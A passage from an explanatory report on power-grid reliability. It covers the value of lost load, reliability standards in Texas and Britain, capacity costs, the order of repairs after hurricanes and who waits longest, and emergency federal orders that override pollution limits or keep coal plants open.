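| Heating, lighting and internet | £111 × 5 days | £555 |
| Cooking, with an increase for vulnerability | £112.50 × 5 days | £562.50 |
| Risk to health from cold | £5 × 5 days | £25 |
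| Electric car, after the first day | £35 × 4 days | £140 |
| Disrupted work | £25 × 4 days | £100 |
| Spoiled food | once | £86 |

The total is about £2,304, nearly three times the VOLL alone. The consultants add further costs for the closure of shops and pharmacies. They present all their figures as rough guides for investment.

This method would also reverse the Texas result on rotation. The VOLL part grows in proportion to time, so it is the same whether one household loses power for 16 hours or 16 households lose it for an hour each. The other costs apply only to cuts of more than 12 hours, so concentrating the shortage on one household now costs more than rotating it.

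The largest additions are for things with a market price. The consultants value lost heating, lighting and internet at the cost of alternative accommodation, for example. The risk to health adds only £25 to the vulnerable household's total, compared with £140 for being unable to charge the car.

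## How much reliability should customers pay for?

Planners design every grid to run short occasionally, because preventing the last few shortages costs far more than preventing the first. ERCOT (2024) simulated the Texas grid, adding gas turbines to the plants it expected to have in 2026. About 1,100 MW of new turbines limited shortages to one every ten years on average. Eliminating shortages from the simulations took 19,292 MW and raised the system's yearly cost by a further $1.4 billion. The simulations drew on only 42 years of weather, so even that grid could run short, and planners have to decide how many shortages to accept.

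### Hours, megawatt-hours and days

The most common target is the loss of load expectation (LOLE), which measures the expected hours of shortage per year but not how deep the shortages are. A grid that is 50 MW short for three hours a year and one that is 5,000 MW short for three hours both have a LOLE of three hours, although the larger shortage affects about a hundred times as many customers. Expected unserved energy measures the amount of electricity not supplied, so it reflects both depth and duration. It would be 150 MWh a year for the first grid and 15,000 MWh for the second.

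North American planners usually aim to limit shortages to "one day in ten years". ERCOT calls this a widely accepted industry standard, but its origin is uncertain. Engineers tend to trace it to American papers of the late 1940s and 1950s, and nobody seems to have derived it from customers' losses. Planners normally take it to mean one day with a shortage, however brief, but it could also mean 24 hours of shortage in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. In ERCOT's simulations under the usual reading, no shortage lasted more than 13 hours, so the average was at most about 1.3 hours a year.

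### The cost of one more megawatt

Economists derive a target by asking what one more megawatt of capacity would achieve. If a grid is short for *L* hours a year, the extra megawatt supplies one more MWh in each of those hours, which saves customers *L* × VOLL. Each addition also leaves fewer hours of shortage, so the next one saves less. It is worth adding capacity until the saving only just covers the cost:

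yearly cost of 1 MW = VOLL × hours of shortage

LOLE = yearly cost of 1 MW ÷ VOLL

The yearly cost, called the cost of new entry (CONE), is what a new plant must earn each year for a developer to build it. *ERCOT CONE for 2026*, by Newell, Thompson and colleagues, estimates it for a gas plant in Texas. Construction costs $1,764 per kilowatt, and the developer has to recover about 14% of that, or $246, each year. Fixed running costs add $47, for a total of $293 per kilowatt a year, or $293,000 per MW.

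With the overall VOLL of $35,685 per MWh, the best LOLE is 293,000 ÷ 35,685, or 8.2 hours a year. That is at least six times what the one-in-ten rule allows. For the rule to be worth its cost, customers would have to lose about $225,000 for each MWh not supplied.

The answer changes a great deal with the inputs. ERCOT's simulations assumed a much cheaper plant, at $119,000 per MW:

| Value of lost load used | $/MWh | Best LOLE at $293,000 per MW (hours) | Best LOLE at $119,000 per MW (hours) |
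|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 35,685 | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| Without transmission-connected customers | 61,394 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Homes only | 3,964 | 73.9 | 30.0 |

Newell and colleagues based their estimate on small turbines derived from aircraft engines, because developers in Texas were building almost no other gas-fired plants. A single large turbine would cost about half as much per megawatt, but developers told them that several small units reduce the risk of having nothing to sell when prices are highest. By making breakdowns costly, the market may therefore make new capacity more expensive.

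The middle row leaves out factories and other large sites connected directly to the transmission grid. These sites rarely lose power in a shortage, because network companies cut local feeders instead. Excluding them lowers the average consumption of larger businesses by three-quarters but lowers their loss from an hour's power cut by only a third, so the loss per MWh rises. Brattle suggested that the higher value might be more relevant to decisions about new generation, since it describes the customers an operator would cut off. ERCOT preferred the overall value, partly because it knew of no other region that excluded those sites.

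Households' answers alone would justify almost 74 hours of shortage a year. But homes and businesses draw on the same power stations, so regulators can't easily buy less generation for one group and more for the other. Under any common standard, some households pay for more reliability than they say they want, and some businesses get less than they say they want.

Staff at the state's Public Utility Commission recommended $30,000, giving less weight to the extreme value for small businesses, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. In August 2024 the commissioners adopted a single value of $35,685, and one of them remarked, "We have to start somewhere." Using $35,685 instead of $30,000 in the formula lowers the best LOLE from 9.8 hours to 8.2.

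The formula also assumes that the loss per MWh stays the same however long a shortage lasts. With the Texas value for a four-hour cut, $13,340 per MWh, the best LOLE is 22 hours. The formula leaves out the money a new plant can save on ordinary days by replacing more expensive generation, which is a reason to build more capacity than it gives.

### Britain's three hours

Britain used this formula to set its three-hour standard. The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) divided a yearly cost of £47,180 per MW by a VOLL of £16,950 per MWh, which gave 2.8 hours. Other plausible inputs gave results from 0.9 to 6.4 hours. Using households' losses alone would have given 4.6 hours, and using small businesses' losses alone would have given 1.3. Officials left out large industrial users because they assumed these users could respond to high prices or earn money by offering to use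 less.

Both inputs are now more than ten years old. The new British VOLL is almost the same as the old one after inflation, so any change to the standard would depend mainly on the cost of building a plant. DESNZ's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), a review for the energy ministry, found that British law counts hours of lost load from the operator's first emergency measure, which may only be a small reduction in voltage, while VOLL measures the cost of actual disconnections. The formula therefore overstates the harm in some of those hours, which makes its recommended capacity too high.

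NESO's method for choosing how much capacity to buy adds more caution. It calculates the regret of each decision in a range of possible futures, meaning how much more that decision would cost than the best one for that future. The method then selects the decision whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose another 1,000 MW would cost £49 million a year. In a mild winter nobody needs it, so the regret from buying it is £49 million. In a hard winter, not buying it leaves the country 1,000 MW short for eight hours. At £17,000 per MWh, that shortage costs £136 million, and subtracting the £49 million saved leaves a regret of £87 million. The method leads to buying the capacity because 87 is more than 49, regardless of how likely a hard winter is. If a hard winter came one year in ten, the extra capacity would save an average of £13.6 million a year, much less than it cost.

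For winter 2027–28, NESO added another 400 MW as a "risk premium", to match the caution of earlier years. The panel pointed out that NESO would take some of the blame for a blackout but pays nothing for surplus capacity. It found no evidence that NESO had substantially exploited this position. Ministers have a similar incentive and have also repeatedly chosen more security than the three-hour standard requires. The law firm CMS's *Capacity Market reset* reports that the government has kept the standard for the latest auctions.

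### What the Texas standard adds

Texas regulators adopted their own standard in August 2024, and it limits the length and depth of shortages as well as their frequency. A shortage should happen no more than once in ten years on average, last less than 12 hours, and not be so deep that network companies can't rotate the power cuts among customers. The standard allows a small chance of exceeding the limits on length and depth.

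The limit on length mainly protects people whose losses grow the longer an outage lasts, such as those in electrically heated homes or with a medical device on a battery. The limit on depth protects the rotation of outages, which failed in February 2021. ERCOT surveyed the network companies and found that, with demand at 75,000 MW, they could switch off about 31,700 MW without touching critical sites, transmission-connected customers or the feeders reserved for automatic relays. It assumed that they could rotate cuts of roughly 60% of that amount, or 19,000 MW. At that level, each feeder in the rotation would be off about 60% of the time, or more than 14 hours a day.

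A limit on frequency alone would not have ruled out another disaster. With ERCOT's simulated grid held to one shortage in ten years, the worst shortage was still 22,375 MW. Adding 4,800 MW of turbines reduced that to about 19,600 MW and halved the frequency to about one shortage in 20 years. ERCOT's cost figures imply that customers would pay roughly $120,000 for each MWh of unserved energy the turbines avoided, more than three times the value of lost load (VOLL) that Texas adopted. The money might still be well spent, because VOLL barely accounts for the deaths and burst pipes that follow a long, deep shortage.

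Cities doubted that the benefits would justify the cost to consumers. *Public Utility Commission Establishes the ERCOT Reliability Standard*, by the law firm Lloyd Gosselink, describes the final standard as less rigorous and more flexible than the original plan. That flexibility matters most for the rarest storms, which do the most harm.

The amount of capacity needed also depends on how many years of weather planners simulate. Simulating all 42 years in ERCOT's record makes the 2021 storm a one-in-42-year event. Using only the latest 15 years made the storm seem much more common and almost tripled the new capacity required to meet the same one-in-ten target. ERCOT recommended the full record because most analysts consider the storm closer to a one-in-100-year event. If the climate is changing, however, older winters may be a poor guide to future ones.

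Britain has no equivalent limits on length or depth. *Exploring reliability standard metrics in net zero transition*, a UK government study by the consultancies LCP Delta and Frontier Economics, warned that three hours of LOLE may not adequately capture the risks of a decarbonised grid. A week of cold, still weather could produce a rare but very deep shortage.

### Bills, shortage prices and caps

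ERCOT's cost calculations support the one-in-ten rule much more than the formula does. Total cost was lowest with just 371 MW of new turbines, when shortages occurred about once in nine years. ERCOT used a VOLL of $25,000, and with the same inputs the formula gives 4.8 hours of shortages a year.

The two results differ mainly because ERCOT counted what customers pay in the wholesale market. The 371 MW cost $44 million a year and prevented about $10 million of losses from power cuts. It also reduced customers' market payments by about $49 million, because extra supply lowers electricity prices. Most of that reduction is lost income for generators. In a related set of simulations, adding 2,600 MW cut market payments by $173 million a year but production costs by only $7 million. A strict standard can therefore benefit customers even if it costs society more than it saves. But generators that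 earn less may close plants or demand other payments.

Generators depend on high prices during shortages, which economists call scarcity pricing. If the price rises to VOLL during every shortage, a plant that runs only during shortages recovers its $293,000 per MW in exactly the 8.2 hours that the formula recommends. With a cap of $5,000 per MWh, it needs about 59 hours at the maximum price. Texas cut its cap from $9,000 to $5,000 after the 2021 storm (Hartley, Medlock and Hung, 2024, *ERCOT and the Future of Electric Reliability in Texas*). To spread the income over more hours, ERCOT raised prices before supply ran out. ACP (2024), a clean-energy trade body, described a surcharge that grew as spare capacity fell and could reach $5,000 when only 3,000 MW remained.

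Texas also lowers the cap once a typical gas plant has earned three times its yearly cost of new entry. Under Newell and colleagues' estimate of that cost, the threshold is $879,000 per MW. A higher cost estimate therefore leaves customers exposed to high prices for longer. Most households don't pay the wholesale price hour by hour, but retailers eventually pass their costs on to them.

Britain relies less on shortage prices. It set them at £6,000 per MWh instead of £17,000, partly to limit the risk for companies that are short of power. It also pays generators a yearly fee for being available, which they bid for at auction. For 2030–31, the government wants to buy 40,900 MW of capacity at no more than £75 per kilowatt, which would cost up to £3.1 billion for the year. Generators also keep what they earn from shortage prices. The UK government's *Capacity Market Impact Assessment* (2013)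 assumed that they would deduct this income from their bids. This depends on the auction being competitive.

Under either system, nearly everyone pays for spare capacity, but some people gain more from it than others. Reducing shortages in Texas from one in ten years to one in 20 would cost about $250 million a year, or just under $10 for each of ERCOT's 26 million customers. A household on a hospital's protected feeder would pay its share but gain little. Most of the benefit would go to people on unprotected feeders, especially those who can't afford a battery. The same charge would also take a larger share of a poor household's income.

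### Averages and the worst-served customers

Spare power stations don't prevent most of the power cuts that customers experience, which come from faults on local lines. Utilities and regulators track these with two averages, which the Texas Administrative Code's *16 Tex. Admin. Code § 25.52* defines as follows:

SAIFI = total number of customer interruptions ÷ number of customers

SAIDI = total minutes customers were without power ÷ number of customers

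The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the average number of interruptions per customer. The System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the average time without power per customer.

Suppose a utility has 100,000 customers. All but 100 of them lose power for an hour a year, and those 100, at the end of an old rural line, lose it for 50 hours. SAIDI, the average outage time per customer, is 63 minutes, which doesn't reveal the problem. If the utility repairs the line, those 100 customers gain 49 hours each and SAIDI falls by 2.9 minutes. Cutting everyone else's outages by three minutes would lower it slightly more. A company that earns a bonus for a better average would choose whichever was cheaper, probably automatic switches in town.

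Texas has reliability rules for individual feeders as well as for the system average. For two years running, a utility must not leave a feeder with ten or more customers among its worst 10%, or let such a feeder's SAIDI or SAIFI stay more than 300% above the system average. Some feeders will always be in the worst 10%, so the aim is to stop the same customers from staying there. In Britain, Ofgem has defined worst-served customers as those with at least 12 high-voltage interruptions in three years, and sets aside money to improve their supply. These rules give up some improvement in the average to help a small number of people, which would not be justified if only total minutes of interruption counted.

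Better information can help too. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting Amendments to §25.52* requires utilities to run online outage maps in English and Spanish. Residents can see which areas have lost power during an emergency, but a live map is of limited use for finding the streets with the worst service unless someone saves the data.

### Data centres and the cost of the same standard

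Keeping the same LOLE becomes more expensive when demand grows faster than companies can build power stations. In 2025 and 2026, this led to a dispute over data centres, most visibly in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states in the eastern United States. PJM buys capacity at auction, and the price rose from about $29 per MW per day for 2024–25 to $333 for 2027–28. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion of the cost of three auctions to existing and expected data centres. The December 2025 auction reached its price cap and still fell about 6,600 MW short of the reliability target.

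Other customers pay much of the increase because the auction pays every plant the same price. Suppose a region buys 100,000 MW at $30,000 per MW, for $3 billion a year. Data centres then add 5,000 MW of demand and the price doubles, raising the bill to $6.3 billion. If everyone pays in proportion to demand, the data centres pay $0.3 billion and existing customers pay $6 billion, twice as much for the same standard.

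Consumer advocates want data centres to bring their own generation or pay for the extra capacity. Technology companies reply that prices would have risen anyway, because old plants are closing and new ones wait years for a grid connection. They also argue that large, steady customers help pay for the network. In Texas, the argument extends to power lines. Life:Powered (2026), a campaign by a conservative think tank, objects that a planned high-voltage network would shift costs and risks onto the public. It wants more power stations near the demand and special tools for managing large new customers.

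Data centres can also make a shortage worse for other customers. ERCOT's estimate of how much load companies can cut in rotating outages doesn't include future customers connected to the transmission grid. If a new 1,000 MW site connected this way keeps running in a shortage, the operator has to cut another 1,000 MW from the same local feeders. Texas has since passed a law to make some large new sites reduce their demand in an emergency.

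Planners don't know how many of the proposed data centres will open. If they buy capacity for sites that never open, customers pay for plants they don't need. If they leave out sites that do open, shortages become more likely than the standard allows. The British panel asked NESO to separate two questions that a single demand forecast can blur: how many data centres will be built and connected, and how much of their maximum power they will use.

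## Who gets power back first after a storm?

After a storm, utilities generally first repair the equipment that everything else depends on, then the lines to hospitals and other critical sites, and then whatever reconnects the most customers. Hurricane Beryl cut power to 2.7 million customers in and around Houston in July 2024, and a week later hundreds of thousands of people still had no power.

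### The usual sequence

Texas regulators sent questions to 65 electric utilities after the storm. Venegoni (2024), in *Investigation of Emergency Preparedness and Response by Utilities in Houston*, reports that all of them try to give priority to critical sites and to the damage that affects the most customers. In practice, the order is roughly as follows:

| What crews repair | Whom it reconnects | Why it comes at this point |
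|---|---|---|
| Transmission lines | Whole towns or districts | Nothing further down works without them |
| Substations | Several neighbourhoods | No feeder works without its substation |
| Feeders with critical sites | A hospital or fire station, and its neighbours | The utility's choice |
| Other feeders, largest first | Hundreds or thousands of homes | The utility's choice |
| Transformers and single service lines | One side of a street, or one home | They need a working feeder; the order among them is a choice |

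Physics fixes the order in which power returns along any single path from a power station to a home. If a crew mends the wire to a house while its substation is still dead, the house stays without power. Tan, Qiu and colleagues (2017), in *Scheduling Post-Disaster Repairs in Electricity Distribution Networks*, call this a "soft" constraint because crews can make the repairs in any order, but customers get power only once everything upstream of them works. Within that constraint, their programs look for the schedule with the fewest total hours of interruption.

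Crews can choose what to repair first where the network branches. If a storm has damaged two feeders from the same working substation, they can start with either one. Many feeders form loops, so an operator can supply the homes beyond a break from the other end. A radial feeder has only one source, so customers beyond a break have to wait for the repair. Radial feeders are often in thinly populated areas, where each repair also reconnects fewer people.

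Utilities also choose where to rank critical sites, and they don't all choose the same way. *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages* (Ganz, Duan and Ji, 2023) describes a standard American procedure that also puts commercial and industrial firms ahead of households. Homes that share a feeder with a hospital benefit too, as they do in a shortage.

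### Two repairs and one crew

Suppose a utility has one crew and two repairs to make. Repair A takes 4 hours and reconnects 1,000 homes. Repair B takes 3 hours and reconnects 50. Multiplying the homes by the hours each group waits gives the total:

A first: 1,000 × 4 + 50 × 7 = 4,350 customer-hours

B first: 50 × 3 + 1,000 × 7 = 7,150 customer-hours

Starting with A saves 2,800 customer-hours, provided that an hour without power counts the same in every home. If each home on B counts *w* times as much as a home on A, starting with B is better when

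150*w* + 7,000 < 4,000 + 350*w*

which means that *w* must be more than 15. "Most customers first" is therefore the right answer for anyone who thinks that no group of 50 homes deserves 15 times the weight of the others. A utility that follows the rule has taken a position on that question, whether or not anyone there has discussed it.

Starting with the repair that reconnects the most customers doesn't always minimise the total hours customers spend without power, either. To do that, a single crew should start with the repair that reconnects the most customers per hour of work. If one repair reconnects 1,000 homes in 10 hours and another reconnects 600 in 2, starting with the larger one leads to 17,200 customer-hours without power, compared with 13,200 for starting with the smaller one.

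### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017 and caused the longest blackout in American history. *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Román, Stokes and colleagues, 2019) tracked the recovery for six months using satellite images of the island's lights. It converted lost brightness into days without electricity, so 60 days at half a town's usual brightness counts as 30 days without electricity.

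By this measure, rural municipalities went without power for an average of 131 days and urban ones for 115. The gaps within municipalities were often larger. In Ponce, on the south coast, the urban area averaged 96 days without power and the rest of the municipality 148. In almost every municipality, the less densely built areas waited longer, as one would expect if crews were trying to reconnect the most people soonest.

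Households in areas that recovered within the first two months earned almost twice as much as those in areas that recovered later. Newer and richer housing developments in Puerto Rico often have underground lines and a single connection to the grid, so one repair can reconnect the whole development. Older, poorer districts tend to have overhead lines and several connections. The number of customers each repair reconnects therefore depends partly on what people could afford to build. In three municipalities the rule helped poorer residents instead, because they lived near the centre or in blocks of flats.

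The income comparison doesn't control for damage or density, so it shows who waited but not that anyone favoured the rich. In about 90% of municipalities, Román and colleagues found little sign that utilities had departed from the usual rule. The satellite mainly detects outdoor lighting, and street lamps often came back after essential services, so the figures may overstate how long some homes were dark.

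### Income, race and density on the mainland

A poor district might also wait longer because the storm did more damage there. Ganz and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using data from eight hurricanes that cut off more than 15 million customers in the south-eastern United States between 2017 and 2020. In each of 588 counties, they measured the time from the peak of the outage until fewer than 5% of customers were without power. They adjusted for the peak number of customers cut off, wind speed, flood risk, population, land area and conditions in neighbouring counties.

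Poorer counties still waited longer. The researchers ranked counties by a federal index of socioeconomic vulnerability, which covers poverty, housing costs, education and health insurance. Moving a tenth of the way up that ranking lengthened the outage by 6.1%, or about 170 minutes on average. Taken separately, only two of the eight hurricanes showed this pattern clearly, and one showed the opposite.

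Researchers found no significant link between the length of an outage and a county's racial make-up. Among counties with winds of at least 34 knots, those with larger minority populations recovered sooner. However, a county can contain both a rich white suburb and a poor Black one, and the researchers warn that their null results do not prove that no disparity exists.

Studies of smaller areas differ in their findings on race. In *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally*, Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues (2026) used satellite images of 30 hurricanes from 2012 to 2024, including Helene, to compare census tracts, which are neighbourhoods of a few thousand people. The largest racial gap they found was in who lost power, before repairs began. A tract 10 percentile points higher in the national ranking for minority status was 3.47 percentage points more likely to lose power. Allowing for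 trees and paved surfaces reduced this gap to 0.7 points, which was still statistically significant.

Among the tracts that lost power, the same difference in minority status lowered recovery after 30 days by 0.48 points, which could have been chance. The gap was smaller but statistically significant when comparing tracts within the same county. Tracts that ranked 10 points higher for problems such as crowded housing and households without a car recovered 0.42 points less. These differences are small, given that the average tract had recovered 77% of its lost brightness after 30 days.

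In *High-resolution analysis of power outages and extreme weather events exposes environmental injustice*, An and Kim (2025) put more of the blame on repairs. They used 18 months of daily outage records by ZIP code from California, Texas and Georgia, covering many kinds of bad weather. Dense areas generally had shorter interruptions, but Black, Hispanic and low-income areas had more severe outages than white and richer areas of similar density. Lim and colleagues object that this design can't distinguish weaker equipment from a lower place in the repair queue.

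*Anatomy of a Historic Blackout* (Li, Ma and Mostafavi, 2025) reports that richer parts of Houston recovered faster after Beryl, and that poorer parts were slower even where the infrastructure should have made repairs easier. The pattern was more mixed after Hurricane Ida, which hit Louisiana in 2021. *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards* (2022) reports that the poorest quarter of areas waited about three days longer on average. But near the coast higher-income ZIP codes waited longer, while inland lower-income ones did, and population seems to have mattered more than income.

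Researchers who control for density test whether poor or minority areas wait longer than the speed rule alone would explain. A utility that follows the rule can pass this test even if its poorest customers get power back last. Results without the control include the effects of the rule itself, so the choice depends on what researchers want to know.

Utilities can apply the rule only to outages they know about. After Hurricane Michael in 2018, officials in Tallahassee, Florida, relied heavily on the number of repair requests from each area to set the order of repairs. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* that areas with ten or fewer requests waited 34% longer than the others, and that poorer areas tended to wait longer. Some of these areas may have sent few requests because few people lived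 there. But a street also looks less damaged than it is when residents don't know how to report an outage. In the Houston area, more than half of the city-owned utilities that answered the regulators had no call centre.

### When each hour costs more than the last

The example with two repairs counted an hour on a customer's fifth day without power the same as the first hour. Researchers on disaster relief use a different measure called deprivation cost, the harm a person suffers from going without something essential. This harm grows faster the longer the shortage lasts. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) credits the idea to Holguín-Veras and colleagues, and says it was originally meant to help decide where relief supplies should go.

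Li, Ahmadiani and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to electricity in *Estimating Deprivation Cost Functions for Power Outages During Disasters*. They surveyed residents of Harris County, which includes most of Houston, and used their stated choices to estimate how much they would pay to have power restored. Each additional hour without power cost more than the one before.

In most estimates of the value of lost load, including the Texas survey, each extra hour of an outage adds less cost than the one before. *Optimal Distribution System Restoration via Tractable Modeling of Decision-Dependent Interruption Cost* (2024) takes its costs from Berkeley Lab's calculator, which follows the same pattern. A repair program that uses these costs gives the customers who have waited longest the lowest priority for the next crew, while one that uses deprivation costs gives them the highest.

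Suppose that harm grows with the square of the hours without power. The 50 homes on B have been dark for *T* hours when a new fault cuts off the 1,000 homes on A. The crew should start with B if

50 × [(*T* + 7)² − (*T* + 3)²] > 1,000 × (7² − 4²)

which is true once *T* passes 77.5 hours, a little over three days. If both groups lost power at the same moment, however, A should still come first, because the harm in the larger group is growing just as quickly. Deprivation cost therefore protects people from being overtaken again and again by newer faults, but it does little for a small group in a storm that cuts everyone off at once. To move such a group forward, a utility has to decide that its members suffer more from the same wait.

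In *Quantifying the Social Costs of Power Outages and Restoration Disparities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) calculated deprivation by ZIP code for Beryl, Ida, and the Florida outages from Helene and Milton, and found a heavier burden in lower-income areas. Another version of the paper's abstract gives costs in dollars, from $411 million for Helene ($285 per person) to $1.5 billion for Ida ($1,757 per person). These amounts are best treated as rough, because Beryl's total of $629 million, at $674 per person, implies about 930,000 people, yet more than two million customers lost power. The researchers also found that restoration time was the best predictor of the cost, as expected, since they calculated the cost from the time people spent without power.

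### People who depend on medical equipment

A home with a ventilator is the obvious candidate for a higher weight. If one of the 50 homes on B has a ventilator and every other home counts as 1, the crew should start with B only if the patient's home counts for more than 701 ordinary homes. Many people would accept that, since the patient may die. But if one of the 1,000 homes on A has a ventilator too, each patient's home must count for more than 2,801 ordinary homes to put B first, because starting with A now also helps a patient. Knowing where patients live will therefore change the order mainly among small repairs of similar size. A generator or charged battery will usually reach a patient at the end of a long queue before the feeder is repaired.

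The Texas utilities count homes with life-sustaining equipment as critical loads, so crews there may take them into account. To join the register, a household must apply and have a doctor confirm that someone living there depends on an electrical device. The register therefore misses people who have never heard of it, people without a regular doctor, and patients who recently came home from hospital. It also doesn't record who has a battery or has already left town.

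Insurance records can be used to find some of the people who never applied. The federal health department uses Medicare claims to count patients who rely on electrical equipment at home, and publishes the totals by ZIP code. The count misses most people with other insurance or none. In an emergency, the department can give names and addresses to public health authorities, who may use them to check on patients, but repair crews don't receive the list. Keeping medical records from utilities protects patients' privacy, but the people who choose the next repair may not know who is at risk.

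Being on a priority list did not always help after Beryl. The storm affected hundreds of nursing homes and assisted living facilities. Staff at some of them spent hours on hold with their utility, and the representatives they reached often couldn't say whether the facility had priority status. CenterPoint, the utility that serves most of Houston, had no process for contacting all of its critical customers before the storm, and expected those with special needs to get in touch themselves. Venegoni recommends that state law give critical customers a right to reach their utility promptly, and that utilities choose in advance which sites should get mobile generators.

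### The case for speed, and the alternatives

Utilities have good reasons to reconnect the most customers first. Doing so keeps customers' total time without power low. It also needs no information about individual households and leaves little room for favouritism, because outsiders can check how many homes each repair reconnected. People in the countryside also benefit when pharmacies and petrol stations in the nearest town reopen. Ganz and colleagues, who want utilities to consider vulnerability, accept that this could make outages longer overall.

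One proposed alternative is to cap how long anyone waits. But with a single crew, changing the order of repairs can't shorten the longest wait. In the example, the last homes get power back after seven hours whichever repair comes first, and the order only determines whether there are 50 of them or 1,000. A limit that covers everyone in effect requires the utility to hire more crews or build stronger lines.

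A deadline for a particular group does change the order. Suppose the crew has thirty repairs like A to make, as well as B. If B comes last, its 50 homes wait 123 hours. If the utility promises to reconnect them within 72 hours, perhaps because they include a care home, the crew can fit B in after 17 of the larger repairs and finish it at hour 71. The 50 homes get power 52 hours sooner, and 13,000 others wait three hours longer. The average outage rises about 2%, from 62.1 hours to 63.3. The promise still gives each of the 50 homes 15 times the weight of the others, but many people would find that easier to accept when the delay for the others is three hours.

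Other proposals put the weights or limits directly into the repair schedule. Ganz and colleagues suggest that small communities without backup power or the money to evacuate could be reconnected before larger ones whose residents have generators or have already left. Jiang and colleagues limit how far outage times may differ between high-, middle- and low-income areas. Tested on the Tallahassee data, their machine-learning program cut the average outage by 3.6% and the inequality between areas by 14.2%, compared with the best rival program. It probably improved both because it also predicted repair times better. The test doesn't show that the limit on inequality could be tightened without lengthening the average outage, or how the program would compare with the city's own dispatchers.

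Regulators can also penalise utilities for long outages. Since 1998, Texas has excluded from its reliability averages any extreme weather that cuts off at least 10% of a utility's customers. A household that spent ten days without power after Beryl therefore doesn't affect the figures the state uses to judge its utility. The regulator's staff have proposed a separate standard for major storms, with penalties. They also want utilities to replace older poles with ones that meet current standards for wind and ice, starting with circuits that serve critical facilities or underserved communities. If Lim and colleagues are right that the largest racial gap is in who loses power at all, stronger poles in those places may reduce that gap more than any change to the order of repairs.

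## What may be sacrificed in an emergency?

In an emergency, grid operators and utilities may have to weigh losses that have no common unit. An operator who is short of power can sometimes keep homes connected by accepting dirtier air or shutting down a data centre. In dangerous fire weather, a utility may cut off customers it could easily supply, because a live line might start a fire.

### Running plants above their pollution limits

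American power plants have permits that limit their emissions, so a plant may have to reduce its output or stay off even during a shortage. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935 lets the Secretary of Energy override those limits. The secretary must first determine that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, plants, fuel or water, or "other causes". The secretary can then order whatever generation he or she judges will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest.

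The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) sets out the conditions Congress added in 2015. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last 90 days, though the department can renew it. The order may apply only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency, and it must minimise environmental harm as far as practicable. The conditions don't specify how likely or how large a blackout must be to justify a given amount of pollution.

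In September 2023, an order for Texas allowed one coal-fired unit and 16 gas-fired units to exceed limits on pollutants including sulphur dioxide and mercury for four hours on each of two days. This kind of order is the easiest to defend, because the shortage was imminent and the extra pollution was brief. Recent orders have been broader. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, every generator in the PJM region could, for about a week, run at full output regardless of its permit, according to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). The Congressional Research Service counts 39 events that led to such orders between 2000 and 1 October 2026, 23 of which began in 2025 or 2026.

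### Coal plants kept from retiring

In May 2025 the department began using the same power to stop plants from closing. Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, was eight days from retiring its J.H. Campbell coal plant when Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered that it remain available. The state regulator and MISO, the grid operator for 15 states, had approved the plan to replace the plant. The department has since renewed the order six times and has also kept plants open in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana, Colorado and Florida. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the grid operators had asked for these orders.

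The Department of Energy argues that closing plants would leave too little spare capacity. Its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* cites a NERC warning that MISO faced an elevated risk of running short of reserves. According to the American Public Power Association, the department also points out that the Campbell plant ran at over 650 MW every day before and during Winter Storm Fern. The department's *DOE Order No. 202-26-39* (2026) reports that Campbell generated 1.43 million MWh from January to May 2026, an average of about 395 MW. The plant ran regularly, but these figures don't show that customers would have lost power without it, since other plants might have run instead. Giberson's *FPA Section 202(c) Unit Operations Tracker*, an analysis of federal hourly data built with an AI model, found that two other units under orders delaying their retirement generated nothing between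 the start of those orders and March 2026.

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the Campbell order. Three federal appeals judges set it aside on 11 September in the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). They held that section 202(c) covers a risk of substantial harm that needs immediate action by the department in particular. States are responsible for planning for future demand, and the judges objected that the department's reading would let it choose its preferred power sources in any state. They also warned that this reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

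The department still issued a seventh order for Campbell on 13 November, which runs until February 2027, and has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*). The litigation is about who may make this trade-off. Whichever side wins, someone will still have to judge how much pollution and expense to accept for a small reduction in the risk of a blackout.

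### Who breathes the emissions and who pays

Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from a coal plant form fine particles that can travel hundreds of kilometres, so people far from the plant breathe them too. Burning coal also releases roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh, or about 1.4 million tonnes for Campbell's output in those five months. The net increase is smaller if another fossil-fuel plant would have run in its place. People exposed to the pollution don't necessarily oppose the plant. Leach (2026) reported in *Cost of the Campbell* that the local county board voted 9–1 to urge that Campbell stay open.

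Campbell lost $42 million under the first order and another $138 million from then until March 2026, after counting its income from the electricity market, according to Utility Dive. That is $180 million in about ten months, or just under $600,000 a day. Federal regulators approved a plan to share the costs among utilities in 11 states (Latitude Media, *In Michigan, Trump’s coal plant orders have a $42 million price tag*). Customers in Wisconsin alone faced an estimated $117 million over several years (Kiefer, 2026, *Court ruling spares Wisconsin ratepayers costs of keeping Michigan coal plant open*). The new order makes it uncertain whether the court ruling will spare them.

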